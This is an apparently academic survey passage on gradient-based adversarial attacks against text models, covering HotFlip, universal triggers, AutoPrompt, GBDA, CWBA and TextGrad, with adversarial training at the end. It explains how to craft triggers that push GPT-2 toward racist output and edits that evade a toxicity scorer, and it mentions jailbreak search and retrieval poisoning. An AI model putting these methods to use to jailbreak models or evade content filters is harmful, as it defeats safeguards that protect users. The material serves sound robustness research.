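The main test of HotFlip used AG News, a collection of short news stories on four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. Ebrahimi and colleagues used beam search with a width of ten and let the attack edit at most 10% of a story's characters. They also barred edits that turned a word into another word in the vocabulary, since such edits are more likely to change the meaning.

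They attacked a tenth of the 7,600 test stories. In more than 90% of cases, the attack made the classifier give a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence. When they required only 50% confidence in the wrong topic, the attack edited 4.18% of the characters on average. Sometimes one character was enough. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about the Soweto township's birthday switched the classifier's answer from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%.

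Such edits work partly because the classifier builds each word's vector from its characters. A word-level model gives every misspelling the same "unknown" vector, but a character-level model gives each string its own vector, which may be close to that of an unrelated word. For example, changing one letter in "local" produces "loral", whose vector was closest to those for "moral" and "coral".

The edits affected people much less than the classifier. Ebrahimi and colleagues took 600 stories that the classifier had labelled correctly and altered half of them so that it got them wrong. Crowd workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean stories and 85.71% on the altered ones. This is good evidence that the classifier was making real mistakes, and the earlier rounding attacks mostly lacked such evidence. However, the edits are visible misspellings, which a spell-checker may undo. Because flips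 are quick to compute, Ebrahimi and colleagues could also train classifiers on them.

The edits also work on models whose gradients the attacker cannot see. Gil and colleagues trained a separate network to imitate HotFlip's choices and used it to alter 136 toxic comments, with an average of five flips each. The edits moved 42% of the comments from toxic to uncertain or non-toxic on Google's Perspective API, a public service that scores comments for toxicity.

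### Why synonyms leave little room

The same formula works for models that read whole words, but a swapped word is far more likely than a typo to change the meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed a swap only if the two embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the words were the same part of speech. They also excluded very common words such as "the", and swaps between forms of the same word. Under these rules, one or two swaps made a film-review classifier mislabel only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

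One of the 41 came from a review that called "Enigma" a good name for a film "this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". Replacing "good" with "terrific" made the classifier label the review positive. Although "terrific" is more positive than "good", the review is still plainly negative, so the classifier is wrong.

The shortage of such examples follows partly from the formula. The estimate $(e_b - e_a)\cdot g$ cannot exceed the length of $e_b - e_a$ times the length of $g$. Two embeddings of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 are 0.63 apart, while two at right angles are 1.41 apart. The similarity rule therefore more than halves the largest possible estimate for a swap, and it also removes nearly all candidates.

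Michel and colleagues measured this trade-off by running one attack under different rules. The table gives their results for an LSTM that translates French into English, with three words replaced in each sentence. They measured similarity with chrF, which compares short sequences of characters and gives a score from 0 to 100.

| Permitted replacement | Similarity of altered French to the original | Relative loss of translation quality |
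|---|---|---|
| Any word | 74.3 | 25.6% |
| One of the ten words with the nearest embeddings | 77.6 | 15.2% |
| A scrambled spelling of the same word | 86.6 | 23.6% |

Limiting the attack to nearby words reduced its effect by about 40% and made the French only slightly more similar to the original. The measure somewhat understates the similarity of synonyms, which share few characters with the words they replace. But nearby words were often not synonyms. In one sentence, the attack replaced "pourquoi" ("why") with "interrogez" ("interrogate"). Scrambled spellings did almost as much damage as unrestricted swaps, probably because the new words were not in the model's vocabulary.

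### One trigger for every input

Wallace and colleagues removed the problem of synonyms by leaving the original text alone. Their attack puts a few extra tokens, called a trigger, in front of the text, and the same trigger has to work on every input. If $f(t; x)$ is the model's output for trigger $t$ followed by text $x$, and $\tilde{y}$ is the wrong answer that the attacker wants, the attack looks for

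$$\min_t\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(\tilde{y}, f(t; x))\big]$$

where the average is over the texts in a dataset. HotFlip raises the loss for the correct answer on one text, whereas this attack lowers the loss for a chosen wrong answer on many texts at once.

The search starts from a dummy trigger such as "the the the". At each step, it puts the current trigger in front of a batch of texts and averages the gradient over the batch. For each position in the trigger, it uses the first-order estimate to shortlist the tokens, usually 20 or 40, that should lower the loss most. It then runs the model with each of these tokens and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss. Testing more candidates improved the triggers considerably. Beam search made little difference for classifiers but helped a lot against question-answering models.

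For film reviews, Wallace and colleagues barred words that express sentiment, since putting "amazing" in front of a negative review would be a trivial success. They also attacked models trained on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. These models decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). For these models, the trigger was a single word in front of the second sentence. The SNLI figures in the table are for one of the three models they tested.

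| Test examples | Trigger | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | zoning tapping fiennes | 86.2% | 29.1% |
| Negative film reviews | comedy comedy blutarsky | 86.6% | 23.6% |
| SNLI, entailment | nobody | 89.5% | 0.03% |
| SNLI, neutral | nobody | 84.6% | 0.5% |
| SNLI, contradiction | joyously | 86.3% | 73.3% |

Longer triggers lowered accuracy more. Accuracy on positive reviews fell to 46% with a one-word trigger and to 13% with a ten-word trigger. HotFlip, under its rules for preserving meaning, had fooled a similar classifier on only 2% of sentences, even though it could choose new words for each sentence.

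The difference comes largely from the number of tokens the search may use. A synonym attack has at most a handful of candidates at each position, all with similar embeddings, and at many positions it has none. A trigger search can use almost the whole vocabulary at every position, so it can reach the distant tokens that affect the model most. It also leaves the original text intact, so it doesn't need a suitable word to replace, and the correct answer usually stays the same without any rule about meaning.

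That last assumption doesn't always hold. "Zoning tapping fiennes" doesn't change a reader's opinion of a review, but putting "nobody" before "a man is outside" may well suggest a contradiction. Some of the near-total failures on SNLI may therefore be partly reasonable answers to garbled sentences.

Triggers also worked on models that produce text. Wallace and colleagues attacked a question-answering model trained on SQuAD, in which the answer is always a phrase from a given paragraph. They chose a false answer for each type of question and searched for words to put around it. When the false answer for "who" questions was "donald trump", the model gave it 48.3% of the time, compared with 13.8% when they inserted only the name.

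"Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP" describes a search for six tokens that would make the language model GPT-2 more likely to continue with any of thirty racist statements, which the researchers wrote themselves. The resulting trigger was gibberish that included the name of an ethnic group. Of 100 texts that the model wrote after the trigger, 63 were explicitly racist, compared with 2 of 100 after the name alone. The same trigger also led a version of GPT-2 three times as large to write explicitly racist texts 58% of the time, although the search had not used that model's gradients.

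A trigger that works on every input must exploit something general about the model. On SNLI, triggers mostly exploited a flaw in the training data. Wallace and colleagues ranked words by how much more often they occur with a label than chance would predict, and "nobody" came first for contradiction. An attacker could find such words by counting. Adding "no", which also ranked high for contradiction, cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to 2.26%.

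Triggers built from such word statistics worked much less well on SQuAD, where the best were only slightly better than the bare false answer. The SQuAD model was vulnerable because it looked for any phrase of the right type. When Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its question word, their triggers succeeded on 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and on 96% of "why" questions.

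Triggers are easy to spot, which limits their use as attacks. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) noted that the words in "zoning tapping fiennes" occurred 14 times on average in the training data, while the words in ordinary reviews occurred about 6,700 times. They instead searched for triggers among phrases produced by a text generator. Their best eight-word trigger cut accuracy on negative reviews from 82.57% to 8.55%, while a trigger from Wallace and colleagues' method cut it to 2.85%, so making the trigger more natural weakened the attack surprisingly little. Human judges found 44% of the texts with the new triggers natural, compared with 23% for the older method and 83% for unaltered text. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) has the same goal and uses sensible phrases as triggers.

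### Triggers that help the model

The same search can make a model more accurate. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) wanted to find out, without further training, what BERT and a similar later model, RoBERTa, had learned from filling in hidden words. They turned each task into a sentence with a blank. For example, they followed a film review with a few trigger tokens and a blank, and took the model's guess for the blank as its answer.

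The probability of an answer $y$ is the total probability of a set of words $V_y$ that stand for it:

$$p(y \mid \mathrm{prompt}) = \sum_{w \in V_y} p(\mathrm{blank} = w \mid \mathrm{prompt})$$

A small classifier chooses these words automatically. For positive reviews they included "marvelous", but also the fragment "philanthrop".

The search is almost the same as that of Wallace and colleagues, with the goal reversed. It shortlists the $k$ tokens with the highest value of

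$$e_w \cdot \nabla_{e} \log p(y \mid \mathrm{prompt})$$

where $y$ is now the correct answer and $e$ is the embedding of the trigger token to be replaced. The old token's own term is missing because it is the same for every candidate and doesn't affect the ranking. The search then runs the model once for each of the $k$ candidates, on a fresh batch of examples, and keeps the best.

The prompts were unreadable but worked well on film reviews. The best one for RoBERTa, "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" followed by the blank, gave 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for "this movie was", which Shin and colleagues had written by hand. For BERT, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 82.3%. Fully retraining RoBERTa on the task gave 96.7%. On two other tasks, including judging whether two questions mean the same thing, neither kind of prompt did much better than chance.

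A person writing a prompt normally uses phrases that make sense, which are a tiny share of all possible token sequences. The search was not limited to these phrases, and it could test its candidates against thousands of labelled examples. This also makes the results harder to interpret, because a prompt chosen to fit labelled examples may carry information about those examples.

LAMA tests factual knowledge using statements with a blank for the answer, such as a person's place of birth. BERT filled in 43.3% of the blanks correctly with prompts from AutoPrompt, compared with 31.1% with hand-written prompts. Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contains more facts than earlier tests had suggested.

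Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed that much of the gain came from patterns in the training examples. They divided the facts into those that simple models could guess from the training examples and those they could not. AutoPrompt raised accuracy on the guessable facts from 41.5% to 68.2%, but on the others only from 24.3% to 26.7%. Its prompt for the position a person held made BERT answer "bishop" every time.

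Researchers still use the two-stage search, which shortlists tokens by gradient and then tests them on the model. The jailbreak method greedy coordinate gradient adopted it in 2023. *CamoDocs* (2026), an attack that plants misleading documents for a language model to retrieve, discards the candidates that make the text least fluent between the two stages. The original estimate can also be used for defense. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it to choose token swaps in a model's written reasoning, so that a competitor who trains on the text gets a worse model.

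Zhong and colleagues also measured how much accuracy is lost by requiring real tokens. They replaced AutoPrompt's five trigger tokens with five vectors that could take any values, and adjusted these by ordinary gradient descent. BERT's accuracy on LAMA rose from 42.2%, their own measurement for AutoPrompt, to 47.6%. The vectors matched no words, but they were easier to optimise because gradient descent could change them in small steps, without estimating the effect of a whole swap.

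## How can an attack optimise a distribution over tokens?

Swapping a token can move its embedding a long way, but HotFlip's gradient gives only the slope at the starting point. An attacker can take small steps instead by giving every position in the text a probability for each token in the vocabulary and adjusting these probabilities by gradient descent. Researchers call this a relaxation because a continuous mixture of tokens replaces the choice of a single one. Guo and colleagues built GBDA (gradient-based distributional attack) on this idea in 2021. The attacker still has to pick real tokens at the end, so the method only partly closes the gap between continuous solutions and real text that makes rounding fail.

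### A weighted average of words

Let $\pi$ be a list of $V$ probabilities that add up to 1, and let $e_j$ be the embedding of token $j$. In place of a token's embedding, the model receives the weighted average

$$e(\pi) = \sum_{j=1}^{V} \pi_j\, e_j$$

This is the same multiplication by the embedding matrix that turns a one-hot vector into an embedding. If one token has all the probability, $\pi$ is a one-hot vector and the model receives ordinary text. The loss changes smoothly with $\pi$, so backpropagation gives its derivative with respect to each probability.

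In the four-word model, a mixture of 70% "decent" and 30% "dull" lies at

$$0.7\,(1, 1) + 0.3\,(-1, 1) = (0.4,\ 1)$$

PGD reached the same point earlier, and the mixture fools the model into giving a negative label. But the attack fails with either word alone. The most likely word in the mixture is "decent", which the model labels positive. An attacker who draws a word at random gets "decent" 70% of the time and "dull" 30% of the time, and a negative label is correct for "dull".

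Because the model's score is linear, the mixture's score is the average of the two words' scores, so a mixture can get a negative label only if at least one of its words does. A curved score doesn't guarantee this. With the curved score from the discussion of HotFlip, "decent" and "dull" both score 0.5, and the model labels all four words positive. An even mixture of "decent" and "dull" lies at (0, 1), where the score is 0 and the label is negative, but any word an attacker draws from that mixture still gets a positive label.

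### Drawing a token and keeping the gradient

GBDA looks for a distribution whose samples fool the model. For a text of $n$ tokens it stores a matrix $\Theta$ with $n$ rows and $V$ columns, and a softmax turns each row into probabilities:

$$(\pi_i)_j = \frac{\exp(\Theta_{ij})}{\sum_{v} \exp(\Theta_{iv})}$$

If $z$ is a text drawn from these probabilities, $y$ the correct label and $\ell$ a loss that is low when the model is wrong, the goal is

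$$\min_\Theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_\Theta}\big[\ell(z, y)\big]$$

Each row of $\Theta$ starts with a value of 12 or 15 for the original token and 0 for every other token. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so the original token starts with a probability of about 84% or 99%, and the others share the rest equally.

Gradient descent cannot optimise this goal directly. A tiny change in $\Theta$ usually leaves the drawn token unchanged and occasionally replaces it with another, so the draw has no useful derivative. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) offers a solution for neural networks in general. It starts from a known method of drawing from a distribution, which adds Gumbel noise to the logarithm of each probability and picks the option with the largest result. The noise is $g = -\log(-\log u)$, with $u$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1,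 and with it the method picks each option with exactly its assigned probability.

The noise doesn't depend on $\Theta$, so the only step that blocks the gradient is picking the largest value. Jang and colleagues replaced that step with a softmax. In GBDA the formula becomes

$$(\tilde\pi_i)_j = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{ij} + g_{ij})/T\big)}{\sum_{v} \exp\big((\Theta_{iv} + g_{iv})/T\big)}$$

where $T$ is a positive number called the temperature. It sets how close the result comes to a single token. Take the mixture of 70% "decent" and 30% "dull" again, and suppose that $u$ comes out as 0.5 for "decent" and 0.8 for "dull". With the noise added, the two logarithms become 0.01 and 0.30, so an ordinary draw would pick "dull". The softmax gives the following weights.

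| Temperature | Weight of "decent" | Weight of "dull" | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 51% | (-0.01, 1) |
| 1 | 43% | 57% | (-0.14, 1) |
| 0.1 | 5% | 95% | (-0.89, 1) |
| approaching 0 | 0% | 100% | (-1, 1) |

At a low temperature, each sample is almost a real word, but the gradients vary widely from one draw to the next. Raising the temperature makes the gradients steadier but moves the samples far from any word. Jang and colleagues usually started with a high temperature and gradually lowered it, though never to zero, because the gradient would then disappear.

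GBDA narrows the rounding gap by giving the model these noisy samples instead of the plain average. The plain average always lies at (0.4, 1), where the label is negative. At a low temperature, samples from the same distribution land close to "decent" about 70% of the time and close to "dull" about 30% of the time, and rarely near (0.4, 1). Most of them get a positive label, so the average loss stays high and the search continues. The loss becomes low only when most of the probability is on tokens that change the label by themselves.

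The gap doesn't close completely, partly because the samples are still slightly mixed at any temperature above zero. Some draws can also fail even when the average loss is low. Another difficulty is that GBDA draws each position independently. Suppose either "New York" or "Los Angeles" would fool the model, and each position is split evenly between its two words. Half of the draws will then be "New Angeles" or "Los York".

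### What GBDA minimises

For the attack itself, Guo and colleagues used a margin loss, which they took from attacks on images:

$$\ell = \max\Big(\phi_y - \max_{k \neq y} \phi_k + \kappa,\; 0\Big)$$

$\phi_k$ is the model's raw score for label $k$. The loss reaches zero once a wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's by $\kappa$, set to 3, 5 or 10. Damaging the text further doesn't reduce the loss. The margin probably also helps when the mixture is converted into real tokens, because the attack can then weaken slightly without restoring the correct label.

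Two penalties protect the text. The first, for fluency, uses a language model that predicts each token from the ones before it. If $p_g(j \mid \cdot)$ is the probability that this model gives to token $j$, the penalty is

$$\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde\pi) = -\sum_{i} \sum_{j} (\tilde\pi_i)_j \,\log p_g\big(j \mid \tilde\pi_1, \dots, \tilde\pi_{i-1}\big)$$

so probability placed on an unlikely token costs a lot. The language model needs the same vocabulary as the target, because the columns of $\Theta$ refer to that vocabulary. BERT has no ready-made partner of this kind, so Guo and colleagues trained one on text from Wikipedia.

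The second penalty uses BERTScore, a measure of similarity between texts. A language model turns every token into a vector that also reflects its context. For each token of the original, with vector $v_i$, BERTScore finds the closest match among the vectors $v'_j$ of the altered text:

$$R = \sum_i w_i \max_j\, v_i \cdot v'_j$$

The weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and are larger for rare tokens. The whole objective is then

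$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\Big[\ell(\tilde\pi, y) + \lambda_{\mathrm{lm}}\,\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde\pi) + \lambda_{\mathrm{sim}}\,(1 - R)\Big]$$

Guo and colleagues set $\lambda_{\mathrm{lm}}$ to 1 and chose $\lambda_{\mathrm{sim}}$ between 20 and 200. They minimised the objective in 100 gradient steps, with ten noisy samples per step. For a news story of 43 tokens, $\Theta$ holds about 1.3 million numbers, although a successful attack usually changes only a few tokens. They listed this excess of parameters among the method's limitations.

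The fluency penalty can help GBDA produce real words instead of malformed ones, even if they don't fit the context. In a story about Turkey's membership talks with the European Union, GBDA without the penalty produced "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations". With the penalty, it produced "eurozone Union" and talks "with Barcelona".

After the last step, GBDA draws real tokens from the softmax of $\Theta$ and runs the model on the resulting text. It stops at the first text the model gets wrong, or after 100 draws. In a test published the next year, it needed an average of 5.8 queries per news story, so a good share of the draws must have worked.

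Another mismatch can arise when the tokens become text. GBDA may draw "jui" and "cy", which form "juicy", but the model's tokeniser then splits the word into "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues found that this affected about 2% of tokens and rarely made the attack fail. They measured all their results after retokenising the text.

### How far accuracy fell

Guo and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset. Their targets were BERT, GPT-2 and XLM, a model trained on English and German. The last column of the table gives the similarity between the original and altered texts, measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a vector. A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

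| Target | Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | AG News | 95.1% | 2.5% | 0.82 |
| BERT | IMDB | 93.0% | 3.0% | 0.92 |
| GPT-2 | AG News | 94.8% | 6.6% | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 | IMDB | 93.8% | 7.6% | 0.98 |
| XLM | IMDB | 87.6% | 0.1% | 0.97 |

They compared the 2.5% for BERT on AG News with 10.6% for BERT-Attack, which they described as arguably the best attack on BERT at the time. BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020, *BERT-ATTACK*) was designed for an attacker who sees only the target's output scores. It hides each word in turn to find which matter most, then tries replacements that an ordinary copy of BERT suggests. GBDA's eight-point lead therefore comes partly from its access to the target's weights.

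A second experiment compared the two attacks more fairly. Guo and colleagues optimised $\Theta$ on GPT-2, drew up to 1,000 texts from the resulting distribution, and submitted them one by one to a BERT classifier until it misclassified one. This method needs only the classifier's label, while the other attacks in the table need its scores.

| Attack on BERT, AG News | Accuracy under attack | Average queries | Similarity |
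|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA, optimised on GPT-2 | 8.8% | 107 | 0.69 |
| BERT-Attack | 10.6% | 213 | 0.63 |
| TextFooler | 12.6% | 357 | 0.57 |

The lead shrinks to less than two points, and even that is uncertain because all three figures for BERT-Attack match those Li and colleagues had published for a classifier with a slightly lower clean accuracy, 94.2%. There is firmer evidence that the samples transfer to other models. Texts from the same GPT-2 distributions cut the AG News accuracy of ALBERT and RoBERTa from 94.7% to 7.5% and 10.7%, respectively. On IMDB, RoBERTa's accuracy stayed higher, at 17.4%.

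*TextGrad* later tested GBDA against BERT and found that it changed the answer on 70.3% of AG News stories, compared with 62.4% for BERT-Attack and 49.3% for HotFlip. Guo and colleagues' own figure for AG News implies a success rate of about 97%. The difference may come largely from the similarity penalty. The later test set $\lambda_{\mathrm{sim}} = 200$ on AG News, the top of the original range, because lower values gave very poor text. On short film reviews, GBDA did slightly worse than BERT-Attack, with 85.7% against 86.4%, and took about seven times as long.

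### What a similarity score can miss

A high similarity score partly reflects how much of the text the attack left unchanged. An IMDB review has more than 200 words, so a few replacements barely change the vector for the whole review. The score doesn't show whether one of those replacements changed the correct answer.

Some of Guo and colleagues' own examples raise this doubt. In one pair of sentences, the first says that pesticide concentrations should not exceed official limits "where available", and the second says, "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration in water". The model correctly labelled the second as contradicting the first. After GBDA replaced "no" with "varying", the model labelled the second as following from the first, which is reasonable for the new pair. In another example, GBDA changed "personal computers" to "personal consumers" in a story about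 sales, and the model's label changed from science to business. GBDA also changed "loops of worry" to "loops of hell", which is closer to the original but still not a synonym.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, give a mathematical account of what a similarity limit does. They consider a small change $u$ to a relaxed text, such as a shift in its token weights. To a first approximation, it moves the text's vector in the target model by a squared distance of $u^\top A u$, and its vector in the similarity model by $u^\top B u$. The matrices $A$ and $B$ come from the derivatives of the two models. The attacker wants the first distance to be large and the second to be small, so what matters is the largest possible ratio:

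$$\lambda^* = \max_{u \neq 0} \frac{u^\top A u}{u^\top B u}$$

If the attacker may move the similarity model's vector by at most $\eta$, they can move the target's vector by up to $\eta\sqrt{\lambda^*}$. An attack under a similarity limit is most effective when it moves the target's vector as far as possible relative to the similarity model's. If some change moves the target's vector but leaves the similarity model's vector in place, the ratio of the two movements has no upper limit. The attacker therefore searches for changes such as a replacement that reverses a sentence's meaning but barely moves the similarity model's vector.

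Newer automatic checks have the same weakness. In *SPARTA*, Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) studied models that outline whichever object in a picture the user describes, and used GBDA as one of their baselines. They took 310 pairs of original and altered descriptions, labelled by hand whether the altered one was a valid paraphrase, and tested automatic judges against these labels. The best judge combined a large language model with a similarity threshold and a check on capitals and punctuation. About a third of the pairs it accepted were not valid paraphrases according to the human labels.

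### Other attacks built on the relaxation

Three years before GBDA, *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) also used Gumbel-softmax to average embeddings, but to train an attacker. Gumbel Attack has two small networks. The first gives each position in a text a probability of mattering to the target, and the second gives each possible replacement a probability. During training, mixtures replace both choices so that gradients can pass from the target back to the networks. Once trained, the networks attack a new text in a single pass, putting the most likely replacement in each of the top-ranked positions.

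This made Gumbel Attack the fastest of the methods that Yang and colleagues timed, even including training time. It was also less effective than their Greedy Attack, which tries out replacements on the target one at a time. On IMDB, changing two words with Gumbel Attack lowered the accuracy of a convolutional network by 25%, compared with 75% for Greedy Attack. A network trained to attack texts in general is less able to exploit the details of any one text. GBDA instead optimises a new matrix for each text.

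Yang and colleagues used no penalty for losing fluency or similarity, and for word-level models they drew replacements from the 500 most frequent words. One attack replaced "interesting" with "script" in "the plot line interesting". Even so, when they showed crowd workers 200 reviews that had fooled the network, the workers' accuracy fell by only 7.5% for Gumbel Attack and 10.5% for Greedy Attack, so most of the network's errors on these reviews were real errors.

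*Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) used the relaxation to make typing errors. HotFlip's method for characters doesn't work on BERT, which takes pieces of words as input and so has no gradient for single letters. The paper's attack, CWBA, uses the gradient to find the most important words and cuts each into at least three pieces. It then optimises a distribution over the middle pieces. One penalty keeps a new piece the same length as the old one. Another keeps it similar in appearance, which CWBA measures by comparing pictures of the two pieces with an image network. In one story, CWBA changed "economy" to "econ0my".

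Liu and colleagues addressed the problem of the 70/30 mixture directly. They noted that a mixture may fool the model when its likeliest token does not, and they added a second loss for that token:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{total}} = \ell\big(e(\pi), y\big) + \lambda\, \ell\big(e(\hat\pi), y\big)$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the one-hot vector of the likeliest token. The first term lets the search explore many tokens at once, and the second checks the token that it currently favours. In the four-word model, the second term would stay high at (0.4, 1), because "decent" still gets a positive label.

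On AG News, CWBA cut BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.2%, about the same as the 3.5% that Liu and colleagues measured for GBDA. CWBA changed far fewer characters, with an average edit distance of 17.3 per story compared with 76.3 for GBDA. The misspellings reduced human accuracy much less than BERT's, from 90.3% to 80.8%. Misspelt words are more likely to break into different pieces when the model processes the text again. This happened to 31.2% of the altered words, but it caused only 3% of attacks to fail.

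*TextGrad*, also from 2022, goes furthest in keeping mixtures away from the model. It relaxes two choices, where to change the text and what to put there. Position $i$ has a probability $z_i$ of changing, and each candidate $j$ for that position has a probability $u_{ij}$, subject to

$$0 \le z_i \le 1, \quad \sum_i z_i \le k, \qquad u_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j u_{ij} = 1$$

where $k$ is the number of tokens that the attack may replace. The candidates come from a masked language model such as BERT, so the attack doesn't need a column for every token in the vocabulary. At each step TextGrad draws 20 real texts from the current probabilities and computes the loss on those texts. It averages their gradients, uses the average to adjust the probabilities, and projects the result back onto the constraints. This is PGD on probabilities. The gradients at a real text are in effect HotFlip's estimates,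 but TextGrad uses them to shift the odds slightly and doesn't commit to the top-ranked swap.

An experiment in *TextGrad* shows how much this sampling matters. The attack normally restarts from new probabilities if it fails, so the table gives results first without restarts, and then without restarts or sampling.

| Version of TextGrad, attacking BERT | Success on short film reviews | Success on AG News |
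|---|---|---|
| Complete | 93.5% | 74.5% |
| Without restarts | 90.3% | 68.9% |
| Without restarts or sampling | 78.3% | 54.2% |

Computing the loss on real tokens raised the success rate by 12 to 15 points. A loss computed on mixtures still guides the search fairly well, but it leads a noticeable share of attacks to mixtures that stop working once they are converted to text.

The gap can grow much wider if the target was trained to resist mixtures. The same researchers attacked a BERT classifier whose training had included mixtures of synonyms. GBDA's success rate on film reviews dropped from 85.7% to 27.7%, while TextGrad's fell only from 93.5% to 92.0% and HotFlip's rose slightly. Real words could still fool the classifier easily, but GBDA often failed to find them by searching through mixtures.

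High success rates are again weak evidence that an attack preserves meaning. Four people labelled 100 film-review sentences that TextGrad had altered successfully, and on average they agreed with the original label only 43.5% of the time. There were two labels, so random guessing would have given about 50%. In more than half of the judgements, the reader agreed with the model's supposedly wrong answer. For BAE-R, a query-based attack that the researchers chose for the quality of its text, agreement with the original label was 39.75%.

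### Inside the hull of the embeddings

The weights in a mixture are never negative and add up to 1, so its embedding always lies in the convex hull of the token embeddings, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. In the four-word model, the hull is a trapezium with a word at each corner, and the point (0.4, 1) lies on its upper edge, between "decent" and "dull". PGD with a norm ball of radius 0.6 could also move "decent" straight up to (1, 1.6), which no mixture of the four words can reach because it is outside the trapezium.

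A point inside the hull can be far from every word. An even mixture of "good" and "awful", for example, lies at (0, 0), more than 1.4 from the nearest word. The hull of a whole vocabulary contains mixtures of unrelated words, so it places no limit on meaning. Researchers seeking to defend models therefore used smaller hulls. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) trains models on points in the hull of a word's permitted substitutes, and *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) draws random points from a similar hull of synonyms.

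A mixture does keep a link to text that a free perturbation lacks, because its weights specify which tokens to draw and how often. An attacker can also push the weights towards a single token. *Reward Under Attack* does so with a penalty on entropy, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_j \pi_j \log \pi_j$$

Entropy is 0 for a one-hot vector, 0.61 for the 70/30 mixture and 0.69 for an even mixture of two words. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) applies this to models that grade steps of reasoning, on the grounds that real inputs never contain continuous embeddings.

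A free perturbation has no such weights, so the attacker can only look for tokens near the final vector. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a freely optimised embedding that keeps a model generating text until it reaches its length limit. The effect disappeared whenever real tokens replaced the embedding, because even the nearest tokens were too far from it for the attack to work.

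## Why train a model on perturbations that no text can produce?

An attacker has to turn a perturbed embedding back into text, but someone training a model can feed it straight into the network with the correct label and adjust the weights until the network gets it right. In 2016, Miyato and colleagues trained text classifiers this way to improve their accuracy, not to defend them against attacks, and the classifiers made fewer mistakes on unaltered text. Most of the researchers who later applied the method to transformers also wanted accuracy first.

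In the four-word model, training on an impossible review can help the network label real ones. PGD moved "decent" from (1, 1) to (0.4, 1), where the network labels it negative. Suppose the trainer adds this point to the training data as a positive review. The network can fit it by no longer subtracting 0.5 from the first number to get the score. All four words keep their labels. The boundary between the labels used to lie 0.5 from "decent" and 1.5 from "dull", and it now lies 1 from each. The network now also gives a positive label to "passable", at (0.3, 1), a word that was missing from the training reviews.

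### One step in the worst direction

Miyato and colleagues used an LSTM that they had first trained to predict the next word in a text. They joined the embeddings of a review into one long list $s$. Finding the most harmful perturbation exactly would take a separate optimisation at every training step, so they treated the loss as a straight slope and took a single step of length $\epsilon$ up it:

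$$r_{\mathrm{adv}} = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = -\nabla_s \log p(y \mid s; \hat\theta)$$

Here $p(y \mid s; \hat\theta)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label $y$. This is the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues with the Euclidean norm, so words that affect the answer more also move further. The hat on $\theta$ marks a fixed copy of the current weights, which means that the trainer does not differentiate through the construction of the perturbation. Training then minimises the loss on clean and perturbed text together:

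$$-\log p(y \mid s; \theta) \;-\; \log p(y \mid s + r_{\mathrm{adv}}; \theta)$$

The embeddings are themselves trainable weights, which leaves a loophole. A network could make every embedding 100 times longer and divide by 100 in the next layer. Its answers would stay the same, but a perturbation of fixed length would hardly affect it any more. To prevent this, Miyato and colleagues normalised the embeddings:

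$$\bar v_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}$$

The mean and variance weight each word by its frequency in the training data. Normalising alone did not improve accuracy, as the error on IMDB was 7.33% without it and 7.39% with it.

A perturbation of length 5 worked well on IMDB. The average review has 239 words, so a perturbation spread evenly over them moves each word's embedding by only about 0.3. A typical embedding has a length of about 16, because each of its 256 numbers is normalised to have a variance of 1. Rounding each perturbed embedding to the nearest word would almost certainly give back the original review.

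### A penalty that needs no labels

The second method in the 2016 experiments, virtual adversarial training, looks for the perturbation that changes the model's output most, whether or not the output was correct. It measures the change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions $p$ and $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,q] = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

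The divergence is 0 if the two are identical. If a perturbation moves a classifier from 90% positive to 60% positive, it is about 0.23. The method adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[p(\cdot \mid s; \hat\theta)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot \mid s + r_{\mathrm{v}}; \theta)\big], \qquad r_{\mathrm{v}} = \arg\max_{\|r\|\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big[p(\cdot \mid s; \hat\theta)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot \mid s + r; \hat\theta)\big]$$

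The virtual adversarial loss doesn't use labels, so a model can also train on unlabelled text. IMDB has 50,000 unlabelled reviews and only 25,000 labelled ones for training.

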